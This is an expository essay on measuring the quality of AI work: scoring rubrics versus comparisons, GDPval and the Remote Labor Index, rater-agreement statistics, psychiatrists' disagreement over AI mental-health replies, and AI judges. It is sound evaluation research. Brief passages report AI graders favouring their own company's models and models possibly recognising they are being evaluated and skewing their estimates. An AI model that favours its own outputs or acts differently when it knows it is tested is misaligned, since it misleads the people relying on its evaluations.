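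Judging work by compulsory criteria can give very different results from awarding partial credit. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon has a score of 77.4% but a pass rate of 45.9%. A buyer who looked only at the scores could easily overestimate how much finished work to expect. GPT-6 Astra has a higher score than Claude Opus 5.5 but passed one task fewer, though a one-task gap means nothing by itself.

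All-or-nothing rules also magnify the judges' mistakes. If a job has ten essential criteria and a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that the work meets, about 18% of the jobs that meet all ten will fail. The accounting firm is safer with three essential criteria than with ten, and it should ask a second engineer to confirm any fault that would rule a version out.

### Reliability and marking time in schools

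Teachers and examiners have used both methods for years, so most of the evidence on how they compare comes from education. Van Daal and colleagues describe a study that scored students' work by separate criteria, by a single overall mark and by comparisons. The three sets of scores correlated highly but differed substantially in the information they gave. If the methods rank the work in much the same order, the choice between them depends mainly on what else the organisers want to know. For example, a teacher who has to explain a grade needs more information than a ranking gives.

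Supporters of comparisons often cite their high reliability, which takes many judgements to reach. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 49 assessments. Each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Experts and students' peers were more likely than novices to reach a point where extra comparisons hardly improved reliability.

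In a newer and larger analysis, *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) used 101 datasets from a range of disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough, far fewer than the 41 that Crompvoets and colleagues recommended. But they would also raise the usual minimum for the reliability statistic from 0.7 to 0.8. An organiser who will use the results to reject somebody's work has good reason to collect more than ten comparisons per piece.

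These analyses covered only comparisons, so they can't show whether a rubric would have needed fewer judgements. We can work out roughly when it would. If one mark has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k independent marks:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose a school has 20 essays. If each essay appears in 12 comparisons, the judges make 120 comparisons, which take 240 readings. By the 2019 figures, this gives a reliability of about 0.70. If a single rubric mark has a reliability of 0.5, three marks per essay give 0.75 after 60 readings. Comparing would then save time only if the judges judged each essay more than four times as fast as they would with the rubric.

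But if a single mark has a reliability of only 0.16, it takes 12 marks per essay to reach 0.70, and the two methods need the same number of readings. This comparison is rough because the two reliability statistics are calculated differently. Marks for open-ended AI work can be this unreliable. In a study by Hirota and colleagues, experts who scored AI-written product ideas often agreed hardly better than chance. Comparing the ideas instead might help, but in an experiment by Shah and colleagues, comparing hardly reduced disagreement about advertising taglines.

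Comparisons add little time when the pieces of work are long, because judges don't have to reread them for every comparison. Each of the firm's engineers needs about four days to study the four versions. They could then make six comparisons and complete four rubrics from their notes in an hour or two, so the firm can easily do both.

### Comparing AI work with a professional's

Organisers who want a fixed standard without writing criteria can compare AI work with a professional's work. OpenAI did this in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation saw the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work.

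Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals. Two experts agreed 71% of the time.

The experts also explained their choices, which gave OpenAI some of the information a rubric would have provided. GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they didn't follow the instructions. OpenAI then told GPT-5 to check its work for errors and look at the finished pages, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

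Hiding the labels didn't fully conceal who had made the work. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Brand and Burnham wonder whether the experts judged the work as a paying customer would or went by superficial features.

How ties are counted can change the result a lot. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting had won 50% and tied 21%. Pro leads by three points if ties count as successes and by ten if they don't. Counting ties as successes makes sense when a client only needs professional-quality work. Neither method shows how bad the losses were, and an AI system that writes a better report than a professional three times out of four may still be useless if it invents the figures in the fourth.

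The Remote Labor Index asks about that directly. Its projects came from freelancers, who took an average of 29 hours to complete them and charged an average of $633. Three judges see the client's brief, the freelancer's work and the AI agent's work. Unlike GDPval's experts, they know which piece the professional made. They decide whether the agent's work is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority verdict counts. The best results have risen quickly:

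| Date | AI agent or model | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of the earlier progress came from better working conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. By the time of Fable 5's test, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, supplied over 30 professional applications and had a second AI agent criticise the work before submission. The better conditions are a fairer test of what AI can do for a client today, but they make it harder to tell how much the models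 themselves improved.

In October 2025 the best AI systems matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks but only one in forty of the Index's projects. Both tests compared AI work with a professional's, so most of the gap probably came from the kinds of work they covered. GDPval's tasks mostly call for documents and spreadsheets, while many of the Index's projects call for 3D models, videos and designs. A firm therefore can't use either result as a general measure of how close AI is to professional quality.

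Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept the work. But the six agents in the main results succeeded only 1.75% of the time on average, and judges who reject nearly everything will usually agree. If 94.4% is the share of pairs of judges who gave the same verdict, 5.6% of pairs disagreed. When a panel of three splits, two of its three pairs disagree, so about 8.4% of panels must have split. In roughly four-fifths of the cases where at least one judge accepted the work, the other two must have rejected it. Judges who accepted work at random, at the same rate as these judges, would have agreed 91–94% of the time.

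So the figure is weak evidence of how well judges can recognise acceptable work. At Fable 5.2's success rate, random verdicts would agree only about 52% of the time, so a new measurement of agreement would be much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

They also asked judges to compare the AI agents' work with one another's. Judges agreed only 56.9% of the time, but chance agreement would be about 33% because there were three possible answers, including a tie. They chose opposite winners just 5.9% of the time. Comparing took longer than deciding whether to accept a piece, averaging 17.4 minutes against 11.4, but it showed differences between agents that hardly ever produced acceptable work. ChatGPT agent came fifth of six by success rate, with about three successful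 projects, but third in the comparisons, which also included all the projects it had failed.

The accounting firm has the same choice. If it needs to know whether to replace R today, it should compare each version with R. If it is choosing which AI system to keep working with, it learns more by comparing the four versions with each other, because all four lose to R.

### Ranking and rating the same peer reviews

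King and Worthington used both rankings and ratings from 0 to 10 to compare AI-written and human peer reviews. They had 134 human reviews of 124 papers from a service that pays academics to comment on drafts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and once with web access and instructions written for an AI agent. GPT-5.5 then judged the reviews.

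Before seeing either review of a paper, GPT-5.5 decided which topics a reviewer should cover, so that reviewers wouldn't lose points for not discussing figures if the paper had none. This combines some advantages of both methods, because the criteria are the same for both reviews but can vary between papers. The AI reviews won on every criterion, and the former editors, who judged a sample of the pairs blind, mostly agreed.

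Rankings and ratings agreed, which is unsurprising because a judge who prefers one review will normally give it the higher score. Collecting both from the same judge therefore adds little more evidence than collecting one. Using separate judges for each format would better test whether the format matters.

A list of topics rewards coverage, so it may also favour the AI reviews. Suppose a human reviewer writes half a page showing that a paper's main result comes from a coding error, while an AI reviewer comments sensibly on eight topics but misses the error. The AI review could be rated better on seven of the eight topics, although the author would learn much more from the human one. Coverage was a fair thing to measure, because the service asked its human reviewers to be comprehensive too, but authors also need other things from a review.

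Checking the reviews' claims against the papers gave more convincing evidence, because a false criticism costs an author time whichever review a judge prefers. The rate of incorrect claims in the AI reviews was about a third of that in the human reviews, and the AI reviews contained no invented sources.

King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews, or what would happen if journals switched to them. Someone could test whether the papers improve more by randomly assigning each author one type of review and having experts compare the revised papers blind. This would take longer than judging the reviews, but it would measure how well they serve their purpose of improving papers.

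The firm can borrow the idea of setting criteria first and comparing afterwards. It would begin with the three essential criteria, which only D meets. It shouldn't reject the others immediately, though, because the engineers prefer A's design and its lost payment may take only an afternoon to fix. The firm should get an estimate for the repair and, if it's cheap, have A repaired and test the payments again. The engineers can then compare the repaired A with D and R. If A still loses to R, the firm may learn from their reasons which criteria it left off the list.

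## Whether disagreement among experts is error or information

Suppose the firm has version A repaired, and three of the six engineers now prefer it to the old program, R, while the other three prefer R. Some of them may have been tired or misread the question. One may have found a fault that the others missed. Or all six may have understood the code equally well but want different things from it, because three expect to maintain it for years and three only need it to work this quarter.

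If the engineers disagree because they are tired, asking more engineers would help. If they disagree because someone has found a fault, they should exchange reasons. Neither step would settle a disagreement about what the firm wants the program for. The firm therefore needs to know how much its experts disagree, and then why.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer. It does not correct for agreement by chance, so the 94.4% agreement among the Remote Labor Index's judges was weak evidence.

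Several other measures subtract the agreement expected by chance:

agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce, and negative for less. Cohen's kappa, which is for two judges, calculates the agreement expected by chance from how often each judge gives each answer. Gwet's AC1 is based on the assumption that judges guess only on hard cases, and that there are few hard cases when nearly all the answers are the same. With two possible answers, its expected chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of one answer across judges.

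Kappa and AC1 can give very different results for the same ratings. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. For 27 papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms. They agreed as follows on whether a criticism was correct:

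| Source of the criticisms | Judged twice | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI reviewers | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |

On a common scale, a kappa of 0.12 is "slight" agreement and an AC1 of 0.81 is "almost perfect". They differ here because the scientists called about 90% of the human reviewers' criticisms correct. Two people who called that share correct at random would agree 82.6% of the time (0.904² + 0.096²). The scientists agreed 84.7% of the time, so kappa is (84.7 − 82.6) / (100 − 82.6) = 0.12. AC1 puts chance agreement at 17.4%, which gives (84.7 − 17.4) / (100 − 17.4) = 0.81.

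Judges can agree on most answers and still have a low kappa, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers agreed on 74% of answers about whether an AI system had made anything up, but a version of kappa for several judges was negative. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0 where one judge gave the same answer every time. This happens whatever the other judge answers, because observed agreement then equals expected agreement.

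Kim and colleagues rely on AC1 for this reason, but the low kappa also contains useful information. If the two scientists were equally strict on average, the published figures imply roughly these counts:

| | Human reviewers' criticisms | AI reviewers' criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Both scientists said correct | 470 | 273 |
| They disagreed | 87 | 42 |
| Both said incorrect | 11 | 25 |

Both scientists called 11 of the human criticisms incorrect, out of 98 that at least one of them called incorrect. For the AI criticisms, the figures were 25 out of 67. The scientists therefore agreed much more on which AI criticisms were wrong than on which human ones were, but percent agreement and AC1 hardly show this difference. Percent agreement is enough for an editor who wants to know whether most criticisms are sound, but kappa is more useful for striking out the bad ones, and the counts are better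 still.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works with any number of judges and with missing ratings. It can treat scores of 2 and 3 as closer than scores of 2 and 5. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from shuffling everyone's ratings together. Researchers often treat 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value and 0.8 as good.

The intraclass correlation (ICC), used for numerical scores, estimates the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the items, so it depends on how much the items differ as well as on the judges. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, the ICC for a single rating was −0.15, although the two experts' scores for the 21 research plans differed by only 0.67 points on average on a seven-point scale. The true share cannot be negative, but the estimate can be because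 it subtracts the variation that disagreement alone would produce, and the plans' average scores varied less than that.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI responses

The strongest argument for treating disagreement as information comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented users with symptoms of conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 90 responses each. After a 90-minute session with practice ratings, the psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, working alone and without knowing which model had written it.

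The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the researchers' minimum of 0.40. Disagreement was high on the most dangerous subjects. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their average by 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues say that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but in their table the figure for responses that might reinforce hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is about 0.14 points, with a 95% range from 0.02 to 0.26. Comparing categories near the top and bottom of a list of ten also tends to exaggerate the difference.

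In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different clinical outlooks:

- Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and mostly accepted responses that avoided harm.
- Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold response would make the person close the chat and not try again.
- Psychiatrist C stressed that the AI knows nothing about a user's culture or circumstances, and wanted it to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

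C's rule had a large effect on the scores for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", the factor with the lowest ICC. Few responses contained such a reminder, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. C's average score was 2.1. A's was 3.8, and A thought a response set adequate boundaries if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

Alpha for this factor was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, others systematically scored low. But a constant gap in strictness can produce a negative alpha by itself. If psychiatrist A gave every response a 4 and psychiatrist C gave every response a 2, they would disagree every time, while two scores drawn at random from the whole set would differ only half the time. Alpha would be about −1, even though neither psychiatrist had rated any response above another. Jafari and colleagues also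 point out that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases.

The harm scores are also hard to interpret, because the methods section describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but in the results a higher harm score means more harm. C's averages on the two harm factors were above 4.7, and Jafari and colleagues concluded that C thought the responses dangerous. But if 5 was the best score on those factors too, C thought the responses nearly harmless.

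The interviews still make it hard to dismiss the disagreement as carelessness, because C could state a rule and seems to have followed it. The evidence is weaker for the other factors. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we don't know how closely their ratings would have matched their own a month later.

### When eleven raters would be enough

The Spearman–Brown formula for averaged ratings can also show how many raters a panel needs. If one rating has reliability r and the organisers want the average to reach R, the number of raters is:

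k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Jafari and colleagues report an ICC of 0.269 when they pool all eight factors. To reach 0.8, a panel would need 0.8 × 0.731 / (0.269 × 0.2) = 10.9 raters, or eleven. The formula also correctly predicts their figure for the average of three psychiatrists, 0.525. For separate factors, the number varies a lot:

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Raters needed for 0.8 |
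|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 21 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 16 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 16 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 12 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 11 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 11 |

The pooled ICC is higher than six of the eight separate ICCs, probably because pooling also counts differences between the factors as real differences. Eleven raters would therefore be too few for most of the individual scores.

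Adding raters solves the problem only if their differences behave like random errors. Suppose half of all psychiatrists follow A's rule on boundaries and half follow C's. A response that suggests professional help without mentioning that it comes from an AI gets a 4 from one half and a 2 from the other. As the panel grows, the average approaches 3, a score that nobody thinks the response deserves. A panel of eleven might also miss that average, because about 23% of such panels would have at least eight members from one side, which would move the average by at least 0.45 points.

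### How well experts agree on human work

Experts often disagree about work by people too, as when maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their own projects had already merged. The best-known evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the results:

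| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Committees made different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected if both accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The 2021 committees agreed on 77% of papers, but a different committee would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. Each committee rejected most submissions, so much of the agreement was about rejections. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, compared with 35.1% expected by chance, so agreement corrected for chance was 1 − 23.0/35.1 = 0.34. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), which re-examines the 2014 experiment, notes that random committees would have agreed on only 23.5% of accepted papers.

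Some of the inconsistent decisions were close calls. If we ignore disagreements over papers that a committee had marked as able to go either way, the 2021 figure falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. But the committees were even less consistent about the best work. One picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only three in common. The two committees also reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers, so unanimity within a panel does not guarantee that another panel would agree.

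The experiment gives a rough baseline for the psychiatrists' agreement. Before discussion, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of one review is 0.31 if each average came from three reviewers and 0.25 if it came from four. The psychiatrists' pooled ICC of 0.269 is in the same range. The comparison slightly favours the conference, because a correlation ignores constant differences in strictness and the ICC does not. Even so, an ICC this low is ordinary for experts who give overall opinions on complicated work.

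### The case for reducing disagreement

Many organisers treat low agreement as a fault in their procedure. They train the judges, rewrite vague criteria, and add judges if the scores are still unreliable.

Experts can often agree even when judging how chatbots handle suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, with three clinicians on each conversation. Alpha was 0.77, and all three agreed on 75% of the ratings. The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about safety when it needed to, and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations.

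The 30-item form probably helped the six clinicians agree, but the choice of clinicians may have helped too. All six worked for Spring Health, a mental health company that also employs the researchers, while Jafari and colleagues chose three psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks. Giving those psychiatrists the same form would show how much of the agreement came from the form.

The form also settled in advance the question that divided A and C. Under its rubric, a chatbot that fails to remind users that it is an AI is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm. A clinician who shares C's view can apply that rule accurately and still think it wrong. The high alpha shows that clinicians could follow the rubric consistently, but not that they would have written the same one.

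*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes a way to test and revise such rules. Experts apply draft editorial standards to AI answers about the news, and if alpha is below 0.67, senior experts look for ambiguous wording and rewrite it. On new material, two experts who had not written the standards reached an alpha of 0.83 on what type of source an answer cited and 0.72 on whether the answer was neutral, but only 0.65 on which way it leaned politically. When good experts simply disagree, which the paper calls "reasonable pluralism", a larger group discusses the case and votes if necessary. The paper acknowledges that reducing every case to one label hides ambiguity that may matter.

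If organisers keep revising their criteria until judges agree, the judgments may become more reliable but less valid. For example, the organisers might ask whether every function has a comment instead of how hard the program will be to extend.

The criterion makes a large difference to how much raters agree. In *EduIllustrate*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 20 raters judge the same 30 AI-written lessons on seven qualities. Alpha was 0.84 for logical coherence but only 0.30 for whether the diagrams had a consistent style. The same people rated every quality, so their general skill or training can't explain the difference. The AI models all scored well on consistent style, which left less real variation for raters to agree about. But alpha was also low, at 0.32, for diagram layout, where the models differed a lot.

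Judges may also need more information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met written criteria. Pairs of physicians agreed about 78% of the time (a kappa of roughly 0.38). When a question left out context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for a clear question. Real medical uncertainty did not change the odds. Psychiatrist B described the same problem. Each rater has to imagine the person who will read the response, and different raters may imagine different people. Adding a few details about the user costs much less than adding eight psychiatrists.

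In the HealthBench data, differences in physicians' general leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to inconsistency within each physician. That is too much, because their model has no separate term for the quality of each answer, so some of the remainder must be real differences between good and bad answers. I estimate from the rate of disagreement that disagreement of every kind makes up about 60% of the total variation.

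### The case for keeping the camps apart

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines, and signal when it comes from the judges' beliefs and experience. Jafari and colleagues think the psychiatrists' disagreement was mostly signal, and B noted that there is no objective test for a good response. The researchers doubt that longer training would help, since the psychiatrists might just learn to conform.

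They also object to averaging because it results in a policy that no expert proposed. The objection is stronger for rules than for quantities. If two engineers estimate 30 and 50 hours, 40 is a sensible budget even though neither suggested it. If one psychiatrist requires a reminder that the user is talking to an AI and another thinks it unnecessary, the developer can't tell from an average score of 3 whether to include one.

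Jafari and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each factor and averaging ratings only where agreement is adequate. Where it is inadequate, experts would state their outlook before they start, and organisers would publish the ratings by outlook. Developers could then use the outlook that suits their product, such as a crisis line, and send the most disputed cases to a person. For larger panels, *NUTMEG* (2025) offers a statistical model that estimates how careless each rater is while allowing the true answer to differ between groups. However, someone has to assign the raters to groups first, and on a panel of three, each rater can end up in a separate group.

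Even with separate results for each camp, the developer also has to choose between them, because a chatbot either gives the reminder or it doesn't. Separate results at least show the developer that there is a choice and what depends on it.

Some differences in outlook also rest on factual claims that nobody has tested. B feared that cold responses drive people away, and C thought people need to hear that they are talking to an AI. A trial could show whether reminders make users more likely to leave the chat, and whether they make them more likely to seek professional help. Researchers who describe the disagreement only as a difference in clinical philosophy may never run that trial.

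Reviewers can also differ without contradicting each other, and an author benefits when three reviewers each find a different real fault. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper. Only about 3% of pairs from different human reviewers made the same point, compared with 21% of pairs from different AI models, so a panel of AI reviewers would repeat itself much more. However, 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, highly significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper, although the human reviewer's criticisms were more often correct.

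### How to tell noise from principle

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines noise as a mismatch between the answer a judge gives and what that judge really thinks. The most direct way to look for it is to ask the same judge twice. The accounting firm could have its engineers score 30 small code changes, wait a month, and have them score the same changes again in a different order. Suppose two engineers' scores have a correlation of 0.30. The repeat ratings could show two very different situations:

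| | Inconsistent engineers | Engineers with different standards |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two engineers | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Correlation between one engineer's first and second scores | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Variation that the engineers share | 30% | 30% |
| Variation from stable personal views | 5% | 55% |
| Variation from one occasion to the next | 65% | 15% |

The engineers who gave the same work different scores the second time need clearer questions or more time, and averaging many scores would help. Averaging the scores of those who were consistent but disagreed with each other would mostly hide what they think. Engineers who remember their first scores will look more consistent than they are, so the firm should allow for this.

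Past ratings can also reveal stable views. Hirota and colleagues argue that their business experts had consistent standards, based partly on the finding that the experts agreed more on which ideas were above average than on exact scores. But their measure of overlap doesn't correct for chance. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about 0.33, and some of the reported overlaps are close to that. Stronger evidence is that an AI judge usually predicted an expert's scores better when it had seen some of that expert's other scores than when it had seen other experts' scores. That would not happen if the scores were pure noise, although the AI may partly have learned how strict each expert was.

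A stable view can still be a mistake. The six engineers who liked version C's way of correcting entries would probably like it again next month, because they still wouldn't know bookkeeping. The firm should ask for reasons and show them to someone who might know more about the subject. If an engineer changes a score on learning that an auditor needs the old figure, the disagreement came from the engineer's lack of knowledge.

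Stated reasons also need testing, since people can be wrong about why they gave a score. An organiser can first ask an expert what rule they used, then change only the feature that rule mentions. For example, researchers could add a sentence to half of the chatbot responses saying that the writer is an AI and not a professional. If C's account is right, C's scores for boundaries should rise sharply and A's should hardly move.

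If the three engineers who prefer R are the ones who expect to maintain the program, and they give the same reasons a month later, the firm should report the two groups' verdicts separately. It can then choose between them, because it knows better than the engineers how long it will keep the program.

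## Whether AI models can replace or extend the panel

Suppose the firm keeps the AI system that wrote version A, and the system proposes a thousand changes to the program over the next year. If an engineer needs half an hour to judge each change, judging them all once would take 500 hours, whereas an AI judge could do it overnight.

Larger organisations have the same problem. Testing one more model on GDPval takes its experts about 2,000 hours. According to *Scalable Delphi*, a three-round panel typically takes three to four months, and there is rarely money to reconvene it when the evidence changes. Suitable experts can also be hard to find. Few people know both a field, such as cybersecurity, and how AI is developing, but the 22 specialists at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) thought that useful risk estimates require people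 who know both.

Supporters of AI judges argue that models can read everything, explain every verdict and reassess as soon as something changes. Critics object that an AI judge may share the weaknesses of the system it judges, since both are the same kind of system. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models may realise they are part of an evaluation, which could distort their estimates. Officials may also trust a human panel more than an equally accurate model.

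### The right order at the wrong level

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index, where people decide whether an AI agent's freelance work is at least as good as a professional's. The judge opened both pieces of work in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. To set its strictness, the Center adjusted a single pass mark until the judge accepted about as much of four older AI systems' work as people had. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

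| Work by | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects and the AI judge accepted 43, so the judge must have accepted at least 28 of the 225 that people rejected, or 12%. That share was at least 11% for Opus 4.8 and at most about 3% for the older systems.

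The Center's explanation is that checking this work requires skill with professional software, which AI agents still lack. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, for example, would fool any judge that didn't open the 3D model. Another possible reason is that an AI critic had already checked the newer models' work, so the remaining faults were probably ones AI judges tend to miss.

The judge still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human results (1 would mean the same order). If the judge wrongly passes about 12% of every model's work, all the models look better than they are, but their order stays the same because it depends only on the differences between them. The ranking becomes wrong when one model is better than the others at producing work that only looks good. People put Opus 4.8 five projects ahead of GPT-5.5, and the AI judge put it two ahead, so the judge would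 have reversed their order if it had wrongly passed three more of GPT-5.5's projects.

The correlation is also less impressive than it sounds. If it covers the six systems that the Center names, a judge that correctly ranked the two new models first and second and ranked the other four at random would still average a correlation of 0.71. A developer could use such a judge to spot large improvements, but a client shouldn't use it to estimate how much of the work will be acceptable.

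### OpenAI's grader and models' taste for their own work

Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to compare AI work with a professional's, as GDPval's experts do. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The measure gives half credit when one judge calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The model got at most three-quarters of the way from that baseline to the experts' level of agreement. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, partly because it had no internet access and could run only Python. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading.

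OpenAI's grader, which was built on GPT-5, agreed less well with the experts when judging work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. If models do this, a company that uses one of its own models to grade its models will overestimate its progress.

Lower agreement alone is weak evidence of favouritism, though. The experts also agreed less with one another about capable models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. And agreement figures don't show whether the grader's mistakes favoured the model or the professional. A better test would compare the grader's win rates with the experts'. If the GPT-5 grader gives OpenAI's models a higher win rate than the experts do, but gives Claude the same win rate as they do, it probably favours OpenAI's models.

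The simplest precaution is to use a judge model from another company, as King and Worthington did when they had GPT-5.5 judge Claude's peer reviews. This doesn't remove biases that both companies' models share, such as a preference for long, fluent text. The accounting firm shouldn't use the system that wrote version A to judge whether A is better than B.

### Five experts played by one model

In *Scalable Delphi*, a language model fills every role in a Delphi panel. Five copies receive the same evidence but different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Another copy acts as mediator and writes the anonymous feedback between rounds.

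The researchers first tested the panellists on questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark, showed the panel the other results and asked it to estimate the missing one. Across three benchmarks, the estimates of panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results.

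These estimates are good, but they came from a single round, so we can't tell from them whether the feedback helped. Some of the correlation was also easy to achieve, because some types of task are much easier than others. On the BountyBench benchmark, the correlation was at least 0.95 overall but about 0.71 within a single type of task. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates became nearly useless. So the panellists were relying heavily on what they knew about particular AI systems, which may not help with a system nobody has described yet.

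The researchers then repeated three studies that had used human experts. One was the Cybench workshop, whose two groups disagreed about how much a language model would help criminals write malware. GPT-5.1's panel differed from group A by 5.0 points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. This doesn't show that the panel was accurate, because a panel that close to group A must be far from group B, and nobody knows which group was right.

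The second study concerned ransomware. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the size of a payment, but four of the five panellists on each simulated panel started by multiplying the two figures, which gives $165,000. The researchers found the misreading in the panellists' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. Reconvening a human panel would have been much harder. But the researchers also had human estimates to compare with, which made it easy to see that the simulated panels' estimates were different.

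Agreement was worst on long-range questions. The human experts' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 under strong warming was 120 mm, while both models' medians were about 65 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

The ransomware study also shows how little the personas added. The table gives the average difference between panellists' estimates, in percentage points:

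| | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Feedback made five copies of one model agree almost perfectly but hardly changed the gap between different models. In the Cybench study, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" moved the average estimates by only 2 or 3 points. So five copies of one model are much closer to one expert than to five. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, the average of all five still has 92% of the error variance of a single copy.

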